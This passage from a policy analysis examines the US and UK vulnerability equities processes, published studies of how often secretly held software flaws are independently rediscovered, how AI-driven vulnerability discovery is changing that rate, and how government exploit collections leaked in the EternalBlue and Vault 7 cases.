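- *Mitigation.* Can users protect themselves without a patch, will the vendor produce one, how many systems will remain unpatched after a year, and could defenders detect an attack?

The second group of questions covers what the flaw has contributed or could contribute to intelligence, military operations or criminal investigations, whether it works against high-priority targets, and whether agencies could get the same result another way. Agencies also ask whether disclosure would expose an intelligence source or method. The third and fourth groups have one question each, about the damage to relations with industry and with other countries if people learned that the government knew of the flaw. That concern can favor either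 telling the vendor before anyone finds out or never admitting that the government knew.

For Marlow's flaw, most answers to the defensive questions favor disclosure. Hospitals depend on the program, an attacker needs no special access, and one malformed request gives control of the server. The operational case for secrecy rests on access to one foreign ministry, so it is strong only if the agency has no other way in. But the questions about patching can perversely favor secrecy. If many hospitals take until September to install updates, disclosure does more to inform attackers and less to protect patients. The case for warning organizations may therefore be weakest for those that maintain their computers worst.

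Agencies may also be unable to answer the questions accurately. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zetter Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from many of its own flaws. A vendor may know its direct customers but not which other companies have built its code into medical devices or banking machines. The charter calls for repeatable methods that allow objective evaluation, but only "to the extent possible and practical". The government has not published such a method, so outsiders know the questions but not how officials turn the answers into a decision.

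The board does not have to choose between full disclosure and full secrecy. The charter lists four intermediate options:

- The government can tell certain organizations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. It might advise hospitals to let only known partners connect to their file servers.
- It can limit its own use of the flaw, for instance to one target.
- It can warn US and allied government bodies at a classified level. This protects a ministry that runs Marlow's program, but no hospital without cleared staff.
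- It can inform the vendor by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

When an agency advises users to restrict connections to a particular program, a clever reader can guess that the program has a flaw, and more specific advice reveals more about it. A classified warning is safer for the agency but leaves private users as exposed as before.

### Flaws that bypass the board

The charter allows agencies to exclude "specific, limited categories" of flaws from review because of sensitive operations or agreements with partners. The details are in Annex C, which is classified. Each agency catalogues the flaws it excludes and reports them directly to the board's chair. The other members learn how many flaws each agency has excluded, but the charter does not entitle them to know which ones.

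Zetter Zero Day describes two such exemptions, one for flaws that agencies buy under a nondisclosure agreement and one for flaws that foreign governments share under a memorandum of understanding. The public text says only that both kinds of agreement "could" restrict what the government may disclose, not that every flaw covered by one escapes review. Only someone with access to Annex C can tell how large the gap is.

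The purchases are the more troubling of the two. A seller like Ines would ask for a nondisclosure agreement if she wanted to sell the same flaw to other customers, because a patch would make it worthless to them. So some of the flaws that can bypass the board are ones the government has particular reason to think other people hold, and these are the most dangerous to leave unpatched. An agency could refuse such terms, but it would then have to pay more for exclusive rights or lose the sale. If Ines sold to somebody else, the government might never learn of the flaw and could not warn Marlow. This is a reasonable defense of buying the flaw, but not of exempting the purchase from the board's review. The members could limit how an agency uses the flaw, or advise hospitals on protecting themselves, without breaking the agreement.

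The third exception favors disclosure. If government researchers, or staff responding to a break-in, find a flaw and intend to disclose it rapidly, they can go directly to the vendor without waiting for the board, which saves several weeks. As a result, statistics on the VEP leave out some of the flaws the government discloses.

### What the published numbers show

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It said vendors had fixed some of the rest before the agency told them, and it had withheld the others for national security reasons. Officials have since repeated that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews.

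A percentage alone is little guide to the size of the stockpile. An agency that keeps 9% of 100 flaws has nine, and one that keeps 9% of 5,000 has 450. The percentage also gives every flaw equal weight, so an agency could disclose nine minor flaws, keep one that gives access to every hospital server in the country, and report a disclosure rate of 90%. Timing is left out too, so a flaw that the NSA used for five years before telling the vendor counts the same as one it reported the week it found it.

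The first actual count of disclosures came as the Biden administration was ending, when Senator Ron Wyden published a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the VEP in fiscal year 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions from agencies, and the other ten were flaws that the board had decided to keep in earlier years and later reconsidered.

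These figures are hard to reconcile with the 90% claim. If the board disclosed 90% of new submissions in 2023, the 29 first-time disclosures imply that it reviewed about 32 new flaws and kept about three. At that rate, the ten older flaws released that year would have taken about three years to accumulate. The board may have been clearing a backlog, or agencies may have submitted many more flaws in earlier years. The percentage may also include flaws that the government disclosed only after keeping them for years, or the real rate may have been lower. The appendix omits the total number reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

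Moussouris infers that each time the board had reviewed those ten flaws before, it must have concluded that the risk had not grown enough to make the agencies stop using them. In 2023, something changed that led to their release. If other attackers had begun to use the same flaws, the release would give the public some evidence of how often other people discover flaws that the government keeps secret. It would give no such evidence if the agencies had simply stopped needing them.

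ODNI could not say how many of the 39 flaws vendors had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This is odd, since under the charter, the agency that discloses a flaw is supposed to follow up with the vendor. Perhaps agencies follow up case by case and nobody adds up the results, or they often don't follow up. Either way, the government has published no evidence that these disclosures led to fixes, which are the purpose of disclosing.

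A law passed in December 2019 (50 U.S.C. § 3316a) requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the intelligence committees a classified annual report with an unclassified appendix. The appendix must state how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those it knows vendors have patched. Congress added a duty to publish the appendix in March 2022, but none for fiscal year 2024 or 2025 appears to be public as of December 2026. Some of the missing years may be lawful, because the director can skip the report if the annual report of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) has already given Congress the same information. The duty to publish applies only to an appendix submitted with the director's report, so skipping the report might leave nothing to publish. The government has not publicly given this as the reason.

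The classified reports contain more, including the number of flaws that agencies submitted, the number disclosed to each vendor, and the number excluded from review in each category. But the law does not require the total number of flaws the government holds, so even Congress may not receive the number that matters most in the argument about stockpiles. Committee members could try to estimate it by adding up the flaws that the board kept each year and subtracting those it later disclosed. They would also need to know how many of the flaws vendors had fixed, perhaps by accident, and how many the agencies held before the reports began.

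### Criticisms and the government's replies

The law requires reports about the VEP but not the VEP itself, so a president can rewrite the charter or abandon it without a vote in Congress. An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit must report the change to the intelligence committees within 30 days, but the report need not be public. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who previously worked on strategy for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, told Zetter Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them. With so little published data, people outside the government might not notice. Healey and Daniel have since argued in *After the Flood* (2026) that the number of flaws AI is finding requires changes to the process.

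A policy is easier to update than a law, and the government might need to change its deadlines quickly if the number of flaws found suddenly rises. But Congress could put the basic duties into law, such as submitting every flaw and reporting the number held, and still leave the deadlines to the White House.

The NSA serves as executive secretariat, which invites suspicion because the agency both breaks into foreign computers and helps to protect American ones. The secretariat circulates submissions, joins the talks when agencies disagree, keeps the records and writes the annual report. The charter requires it to act neutrally and independently, and the VEP director on the NSC staff may give the job to another agency. Because the secretariat has no vote of its own, the arrangement is probably less harmful than it looks if the other agencies are well informed, but the NSA has more influence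 over what they know. The NSA also takes responsibility for flaws in systems or encryption products it has certified, and submits them itself. In those cases it is the submitting agency, the record keeper and part of the defense delegation on the board.

Civil liberties groups objected to the original process because only government agencies took part and nobody outside them supervised it. Rob Joyce replied in his statement on the 2017 charter, reproduced in *Document* (Sauter, 2017), that the board includes agencies with protective missions as well as the State and Commerce departments, and that it considers commercial and international interests alongside defense and intelligence. But every member works for the same president, and the vendor, who usually knows the product best, cannot take part without learning the secret.

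Joyce mainly argued against the government disclosing every flaw, which he called "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". He said criminals and hostile states would keep looking for flaws and exploiting them whatever the United States did. He added that the government can't see which flaws its adversaries have found, so its disclosures are unlikely to close the holes those adversaries use.

The first point is fair, but a critic can accept it and still want a legal duty to review every flaw and a published count of those kept. The second doesn't follow. If the government cannot see what its adversaries have found, it has no basis for assuming that their flaws differ from its own. The overlap might be large or almost nonexistent, and only measuring how often people find the same flaws independently could show which.

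Joyce also predicted that reporters would write about "massive stockpiles", said this was untrue, and promised annual reports with figures that would support him. The first public count came out about seven years later and did not include the size of the stockpile. Joyce may well have been right, since a process that disclosed 39 flaws in a year does not look like one with thousands of new submissions. But that inference rests on a single year and doesn't cover flaws that bypass the board. An aide to Wyden told Zetter Zero Day that the public also doesn't know how often the agencies agree unanimously, how often those with offensive missions outvote those with defensive ones, or how many decisions come from appeals. The government could probably publish totals for all three without revealing any flaw or target.

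### The British process

The United Kingdom published its own rules in November 2018, a year after the United States. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, runs the process, and its defensive arm is the NCSC. The process has three levels, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies examines the flaw. An Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, then considers it, bringing in other departments as required. An oversight committee led by the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process is working and can decide cases that the board refers to it.

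Britain starts from a similar position to the US. Officials presume that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, and keep it secret only for a clear and overriding national security benefit. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that they review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), the former GCHQ director Robert Hannigan said that Britain also releases more than 90% of the flaws it discovers. Neither government has published how many flaws it holds.

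Britain gives the leading role to defenders, but they work inside the spy agency. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from a coalition of technology companies, welcomed the publication but complained that the decision-makers seemed to come almost entirely from the intelligence community. It called for seats for industry and nongovernmental organizations. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended the connection with GCHQ. Quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that if the NCSC were separate, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be less likely to see them or influence what happened to them. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to the secrets, but a weaker one against adding outsiders with clearances to the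 board.

The more important difference is that the British process has an outside inspector, and the American charter provides for no comparable one. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office (IPCO) supervises the use of surveillance powers, began to oversee the process at the request of GCHQ's director. Regulations that took effect on 8 December 2022 gave this role its legal basis, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. Inspectors can watch the board at work and attended one of its meetings in 2019. But IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) notes that the commissioner received no extra money for the task, and the office's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%.

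After its first visits, IPCO reported that GCHQ was making careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws. It asked GCHQ to consider how ministers could supervise the process better, and questioned how far the agency was assessing the combined risk of its decisions over time. The last concern also applies to the American board, because the questions in Annex B deal with one flaw at a time. Suppose an agency holds 50 flaws, and other people have a one-in-twenty chance of finding each one in a given year. Keeping any one flaw may look like a reasonable risk, but on average other people will find two or three of the 50 every year.

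## How long a flaw stays secret before someone else finds it

Unless the exploit is stolen, the NSA's silence about Marlow's flaw does the hospitals little harm until someone hostile also finds the flaw. Whether secrecy protects anyone therefore depends largely on the rediscovery rate, the yearly chance that someone else independently finds a flaw already held in secret. The rate also determines how long the exploit stays useful, because someone well-meaning who finds the flaw will tell Marlow, and the patch will end the agency's access.

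Under the VEP charter, officials consider how likely others are to find a flaw, but the charter gives no starting figure. Most of the numbers people quote come from two 2017 studies, usually given as "about 6%" and "15 to 20%" a year. Both figures are misleading, and better readings of the studies give estimates that are much closer together.

### What happened to 207 private exploits

The RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on rare data from a private group of exploit developers, code-named BUSBY. The group shared records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit was "born" when the group found the flaw and "died" when someone outside the group made the flaw public.

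*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report, estimated how long exploits stay secret from 127 whose discovery date and status were known. It applied the methods medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An estimated half of the exploits became public within 5.07 years of discovery. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.39 to 8.84. Because many exploits were still secret, the average depends on the assumption that the risk of exposure stays constant over time.

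The well-known 5.7% figure comes from a separate calculation. Ablon and Bogart assumed the owner removes dead exploits once a year, calculated the share that died each year, and took the median, 5.76%. With removal every 90 days, the median was 0.87%. Over the whole 14 years, about 40% of the collection died.

The 5.7% median and the survival results can't both describe the yearly risk. If 5.7% of exploits died each year, half would still be alive after almost 12 years, but in the survival analysis half were dead after five. An average life of 6.9 years implies a constant risk of about 13.5% a year. The figures differ partly because deaths came in clumps. The standard deviation between years was 6.79 percentage points, more than the median, and a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. For 30-day intervals the median was zero, although exploits did die in some months. The yearly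 calculation also included exploits of uncertain status, which the survival analysis left out. An official estimating how long a secret will last should therefore use a figure near 13%.

The few exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The sample is too small to prove much, but it fits the suspicion that sellers offer the same flaw to several customers.

Ablon and Bogart also tested whether some kinds of flaw stay secret longer than others. They compared flaws by type, platform, kind of exploit, and whether the code was open or closed source, and found no statistically significant difference. So few flaws in each group had become public that the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, its data gave officials no support for keeping a flaw because it looks hard to find.

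### What duplicate reports to vendors show

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected records of flaws reported to the vendors of four widely used products and counted how many had a second report from a different party. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, where they also included medium ones.

| Product | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate report | Share |
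|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from the October 2017 revision. The July version gave a higher rate that still circulates, and The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported it as 15 to 20% within a year. Within days of publication, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. They had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, many of which marked repeated reports of a flaw by one person or by Google's own automatic testing system. They had also applied their rates to an outside estimate of the NSA's holdings, and the July abstract used the result to suggest that flaws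 the government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew that claim because nobody outside government knows what kind of flaws the NSA keeps.

The method counts only duplicates reported between the first report and the public fix, since hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. For some open-source projects, that window may be as short as a week. Vendors also fail to record duplicates. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had sat in OpenSSL's code for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Criminals who find a flaw don't report it. These gaps make the measured rate too low. A few errors make it too high, as when one person submits the same flaw under several names to collect more than one reward.

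More than 60% of the duplicate reports for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report. People seem to find the same flaw at about the same time more often than chance would explain, perhaps because a new tool or a recent discovery has sent them to the same part of the code. Exploit developers similarly told Ablon and Bogart that once someone publishes a flaw, many others search the code around it.

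### Why the two studies differ

Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, whatever their skill. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled private group already had. Flaws that a group selects for operations are likely to be harder to find than the average flaw reported to a vendor. About 60% of the RAND exploits were for closed-source products, mainly Microsoft's, while all the flaws Herr and colleagues studied were in open-source code. The RAND dataset is small and remains private, so outsiders can't check it, whereas Herr and colleagues published theirs.

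These differences are real, but much of the apparent gap comes from comparing a median with an overall share. A constant rate of 12.7% a year implies that half of flaws are still secret after 5.1 years, almost exactly the 5.07 years in RAND's survival analysis. The match is partly luck, since the two studies measured different things. Still, it makes a rate in the low teens a better starting point for the years before AI than 6% or 20%.

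Neither study measured how often a hostile state finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what a government most wants to know. Ablon and Bogart thought this overlap might be higher than the one they measured, because rival agencies search in similar ways, or lower, because an agency with a few good exploits for a product has little reason to look for more. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from a leak of NSA tools. Herr and colleagues noted that someone else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in the leak, but warned that five flaws are weak evidence about a whole stockpile.

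### The risk for one flaw and for fifty

If the yearly rediscovery rate is *r*, a flaw has a chance of 1 − *r* of staying secret for one year. To last two years it has to survive twice, so the chance is (1 − *r*) × (1 − *r*). The chance that someone else finds it within *t* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the risk that someone else finds Marlow's flaw within two years is 1 − 0.943², or about 11%. At 20% a year, the risk is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The table also includes the revised rate of 12.7% and an invented rate of 50%, included only to show what would follow if AI made rediscovery several times more common.

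| Yearly rate | Found within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Expected number found out of 50 in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median) | 5.7% | 11% | 25% | 5.5 |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 12.7% | 24% | 49% | 12 |
| 20% (top of the withdrawn range) | 20% | 36% | 67% | 18 |
| 50% (illustrative) | 50% | 75% | 97% | 37.5 |

Researchers at Columbia University estimated that the NSA held 50 to 250 flaws, a range that Herr and Schneier also used. Even if each flaw has only a 5.7% chance of being found by somebody else within a year, an agency with 50 flaws has a 95% chance that at least one will be found in that time, and an even chance that it will happen within about twelve weeks.

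The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the flaws are independent of each other. Both assumptions are doubtful. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, the easy ones are found first, and those still secret are safer than the formula implies. Marlow's flaw went unnoticed for eleven years, which is some evidence that it is hard to find by the old methods, but only weak evidence that it is hard to find by a method that appeared last spring. If one new tool can find several flaws in a stockpile at once, the expected number of losses doesn't change, but they are clustered, so an agency may go two years without losing any and then lose ten in a month.

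Rediscovery does not always cause harm, since a friendly finder can get the flaw patched. Herr and Schneier assumed in a thought experiment that half of the rediscovered flaws would be unusable or go to friendly or neutral finders, but this was a guess. Both studies rely on publicly disclosed findings, so they offer almost no evidence on how many finders are hostile.

Ablon and Bogart explain how the same low rate of rediscovery can support opposite policies. If flaws are so plentiful that another always exists, fixing one gives users only modest protection, and keeping it secret does little harm. If flaws are scarce but very hard to find, a secret one is fairly safe from rediscovery. Others argue that any chance of an enemy finding the flaw justifies immediate disclosure, because the consequences may be severe. That argument goes too far, because it would require an agency to give up its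 only way into a terrorist's phone over a one-in-a-million risk. The case for disclosure is stronger when it depends on how high the rate is. As Herr told CyberScoop, if the rate is high, governments should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively.

### Whether people using AI find the same flaws

The clearest sign that the rate of rediscovery has risen comes from the Linux kernel developers, who receive reports of flaws on a private mailing list. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the list, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in early 2026, and that most were correct. He added that every day the developers now saw duplicate reports of a flaw from two different people, "something that never happened before".

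By May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, was complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's new documentation states that flaws found with AI systematically surface among several researchers at once, often on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* says the project formally requires people to report such flaws publicly, and TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Torvalds's reason, that they are "pretty much by definition not secret". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, also attributes the duplicate reports he receives to more than one person running the same tools (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026).

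None of these developers published the share of reports that were duplicates, so no one can calculate a yearly rate from their accounts. Linux and curl are also among the most closely examined programs in the world. Far fewer people will use a model to look for flaws in a file-transfer product that only hospitals and law firms buy.

Two companies that sell security products have published results that seem to contradict the maintainers. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a study by Contrast Security. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a more informative test by Echo, which gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same versions of three popular open-source projects, with the same search framework and checks. After Echo removed repeats, false positives and flaws that an attacker could not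 reach, 121 potential issues remained. One was found by all three models, 20 by two, and 100 by only one.

The overlap is larger when counted by discovery rather than by issue. The 121 issues correspond to 143 separate discoveries, because two models found 20 of the issues and all three found one. In 43 of the 143 discoveries, or 30%, at least one other model had found the same issue. So if each model had belonged to a different government, and each government had kept its findings secret, a rival would have known about three in ten of those secrets from the start. The issues were only "potential" ones, and a single test of three projects can't establish a general rate. But 30% after one round of searching is high compared with 12.7% over months or years.

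The low overlap between models also suggests that many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. The same method applied to Echo's counts gives roughly 300 issues in the three projects, of which the models together found 121. This estimate crudely assumes that the three models were equally productive and that all issues were equally easy to find. Some issues are surely harder to find than others, which would make the true number higher.

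The maintainers and the vendors are probably both right, because they compared different things. People who run the same model on the same program tend to find the same flaws, while different models find different ones. How long a flaw stays secret therefore depends heavily on how its holder found it. If Ines used a public model and a simple request, she should assume that the next person who tries the same thing on Marlow's program will find the flaw too. If an agency used a model that only a few organizations can run, its advantage may last only the few months that open models need to catch up. A flaw that an expert found by combining several obscure mistakes may stay secret longer, though nobody has published data on that.

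### What Google has measured

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, is the broadest count of flaws in 2026. Public disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Attackers exploited 141 different flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

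Most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight the year before. Google attributed the overall rise in exploitation to attackers turning known flaws into working attacks more quickly, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more had joined within a week.

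August was different, with 22 exploited zero-days, which may be the start of a trend or just a bad month. The figures include only attacks that somebody noticed. Like Mosk, Google Threat Intelligence Group does not count unused flaws in a stockpile as zero-days.

Doubled disclosures would roughly double the rediscovery rate, from 12.7% a year to about 24%, if the extra discoveries were spread evenly across all hidden flaws. But Google found that many of the disclosures came from a few vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. An agency with a flaw in an Oracle product therefore has more to worry about than one with a flaw in a program nobody is scanning.

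Half of the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI discoveries let an attacker run code on the target remotely, the ability a spy most often wants, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries as medium risk and 39% as low, against 28% and 69% for the rest. AI discoveries are thus more serious on average, though only about 3% of each group rated above medium. Google thinks the pattern largely reflects what researchers choose to point their agents at. It also warns that public records undercount AI discoveries.

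One case of criminals finding a zero-day with AI is well documented. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, called it the first time the company had identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit it believed AI had helped develop. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a criminal group had an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The group planned to use it against many targets at once. Google told the vendor, which issued a patch, and the criminals' mistakes probably limited the damage anyway.

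Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code included a made-up severity score. The case shows that friendly researchers won't be the only ones to rediscover flaws with AI. It doesn't show how many hostile finders there are, or whether any government was holding this flaw.

### Whether the supply will shrink and holders will use exploits sooner

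The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in September 2026 that governments may have fewer flaws to exploit if vendors use AI to find and fix their own before release, according to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Police and intelligence agencies buy hacking tools because encryption keeps them out of phones and computers, and those tools depend on flaws that the vendor has missed. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Francis deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business, likewise expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers build AI into their work, but he warns of a dangerous period before that happens.

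The available data can't yet confirm these expectations. A shrinking supply of flaws should eventually lead to fewer exploited zero-days and higher prices for good exploits. The number of exploited zero-days rose in 2026, but that doesn't refute Green, because attackers might be using up flaws they already had, and his argument concerns what happens after vendors have searched their code thoroughly. Early results from Anthropic's program for sharing its model with defenders, which Mosk studied, are evidence of how fast vendors can fix the flaws they find, but not of how many flaws governments have left.

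The supply shrinks only if vendors remove old flaws faster than they add new ones with each update, and Echo's low overlap suggests that a single pass with one model leaves many behind. Ablon and Bogart called flaws in unmaintained products "immortal" because no vendor will ever patch them. An agency could lose most of its exploits for new phones and still have plenty for old industrial equipment, so a smaller total supply might not protect the organizations that are slowest to replace their computers.

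A related worry is that holders will use their exploits before they lose them. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, an online post written after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, argues that people who expect AI to expose their zero-days have little time left to use them. Its author claims no substantial background in security and presents no data.

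A higher rate of rediscovery favors using an exploit sooner. Suppose the agency could use its exploit against a minor target now or wait two years for a better one. At 12.7% a year, the exploit has a 76% chance of surviving the wait, so the later target needs to be worth about 1.3 times as much to justify waiting. At the hypothetical rate of 50%, the chance is 25%, and the later target needs to be worth four times as much. A higher rate probably also favors use against more targets, which increases the chance that somebody notices.

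The post also lists reasons why this may not happen. The best human-found exploits may not be the kind that AI finds. The most important targets may be worth so much more than ordinary ones that waiting still makes sense. And a holder who expects AI to supply new exploits can lose old ones without much harm, so they are less valuable but there is also no hurry to use them. The 22 zero-days of August 2026 are as consistent with criminals finding new flaws as with a rush to use up stockpiles. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know when each attacker first had the exploit, and attackers rarely leave evidence of that.

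A government can change how often it reviews its stockpile before anyone knows which of these predictions is right. If the rediscovery rate is 5.7% a year, the VEP board, which reviews each flaw yearly, accepts a one-in-eighteen chance that someone else will find it between reviews. If the true rate were 50%, the board would have to review every flaw about once a month to keep the risk between reviews that low.

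## How government exploit collections have leaked

The rediscovery rate doesn't count theft. Someone who steals an exploit gets a working attack, often with a manual, without having to find the vulnerability. Classification is supposed to prevent such theft. Four cases give some evidence of how well it works, although only the first two clearly involved classified collections.

| Collection | Protection | Way out | Time before the holder knew | Warning to vendors |
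|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tools, including EternalBlue | Classified | Never publicly explained | Unknown | Microsoft, a month or more before the worst release |
| CIA tools ("Vault 7") | Classified network with weak internal controls | An employee copied them | About a year | None prompted by the theft during that year |
| Trenchant's exploits | Company network cut off from the internet | A senior manager copied them | About 30 months after the first sale | Not publicly known |
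| Coruna, an iPhone kit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not publicly known, but Apple had patched the newest browser flaw before the known attacks |

### From EternalBlue to WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to a Washington Post report summarized in IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency used it for five years, and a former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Some NSA staff discussed whether to tell Microsoft, according to the part of the same report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit Long Before It Was* (2017). One former employee had worried that a target might discover the exploit and turn it against the Defense Department.

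A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in summer 2016 and continued into 2017, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). The NSA warned Microsoft, but not the public, about the theft. Techdirt concluded that the agency had turned to the VEP only when it could no longer prevent the release. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, more than six months after the first leak. The date on which the NSA contacted Microsoft is not public.

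On 14 April 2017, the Shadow Brokers released a bundle of tools that included the exploit EternalBlue, according to the European Union's computer emergency team, CERT-EU (2019). On 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking them and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into the effect on England's National Health Service (NHS).

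WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated a total of more than 19,000, based on the usual ratio of follow-up visits to first visits. In October 2018, the health department estimated the cost at about £92 million. A security researcher limited the damage that evening by finding and activating a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more machines.

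NotPetya followed on 27 June. In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the US Department of Justice accused Russian military intelligence officers of releasing it. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. According to the trade site SmarterMSP, it then spread with EternalBlue and with Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a computer's memory, so it could also infect machines that had the Microsoft patch. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week.

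The White House estimated NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion. A WIRED list of losses, carried by the digital newsstand Zinio, names six companies that lost about $2.3 billion, so it does not itemize most of the total. Even the itemized losses are uncertain. The list gives $870 million for the drug company Merck and $400 million for FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express. The indictment puts the combined losses of TNT Express, Heritage Valley and a large American drug company at nearly $1 billion. If that drug company is Merck, the indictment's total is more than $250 million below the list's figures for Merck and FedEx alone.

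Foreign spies had some of the NSA's tools well before the public did. Buckeye, a group that researchers link to China, was using one by March 2016. Symantec's *Buckeye* notes that the group's versions differed from those the Shadow Brokers later published, so the group may have obtained them another way. Check Point's *Jian* describes an earlier case, in which another Chinese-affiliated group cloned an American tool in 2014 and used the clone from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited in March 2017. The American arms maker Lockheed Martin had reported the attack to Microsoft, and Check Point takes this as a hint that the target was American.

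These groups may have copied the tools after the NSA used them on Chinese computers, which would not have required breaking into the agency or bribing its staff. Storing an exploit more securely does not help once an operator has sent it to a target who can record and study it.

### What the CIA's investigators found

The CIA's loss is a better test of classification because the agency investigated it and part of its report is public. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the material in spring 2016 from the network on which the agency developed its tools. A federal court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, and in 2024 sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

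The investigators could say only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the network did not monitor what its users did. Users shared administrator passwords and could read old material indefinitely, and nothing effective stopped them from copying files to removable drives. Most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented, so a person with access to some of them could often reach others. Yet the network met all the CIA's requirements at the time.

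The agency learned of the theft from WikiLeaks. The investigators wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on similar CIA systems. No review of individual flaws, including the VEP's yearly reassessment, can take account of a theft that nobody has noticed. The unit had also failed to prepare "mitigation packages", measures to limit the harm if its tools leaked.

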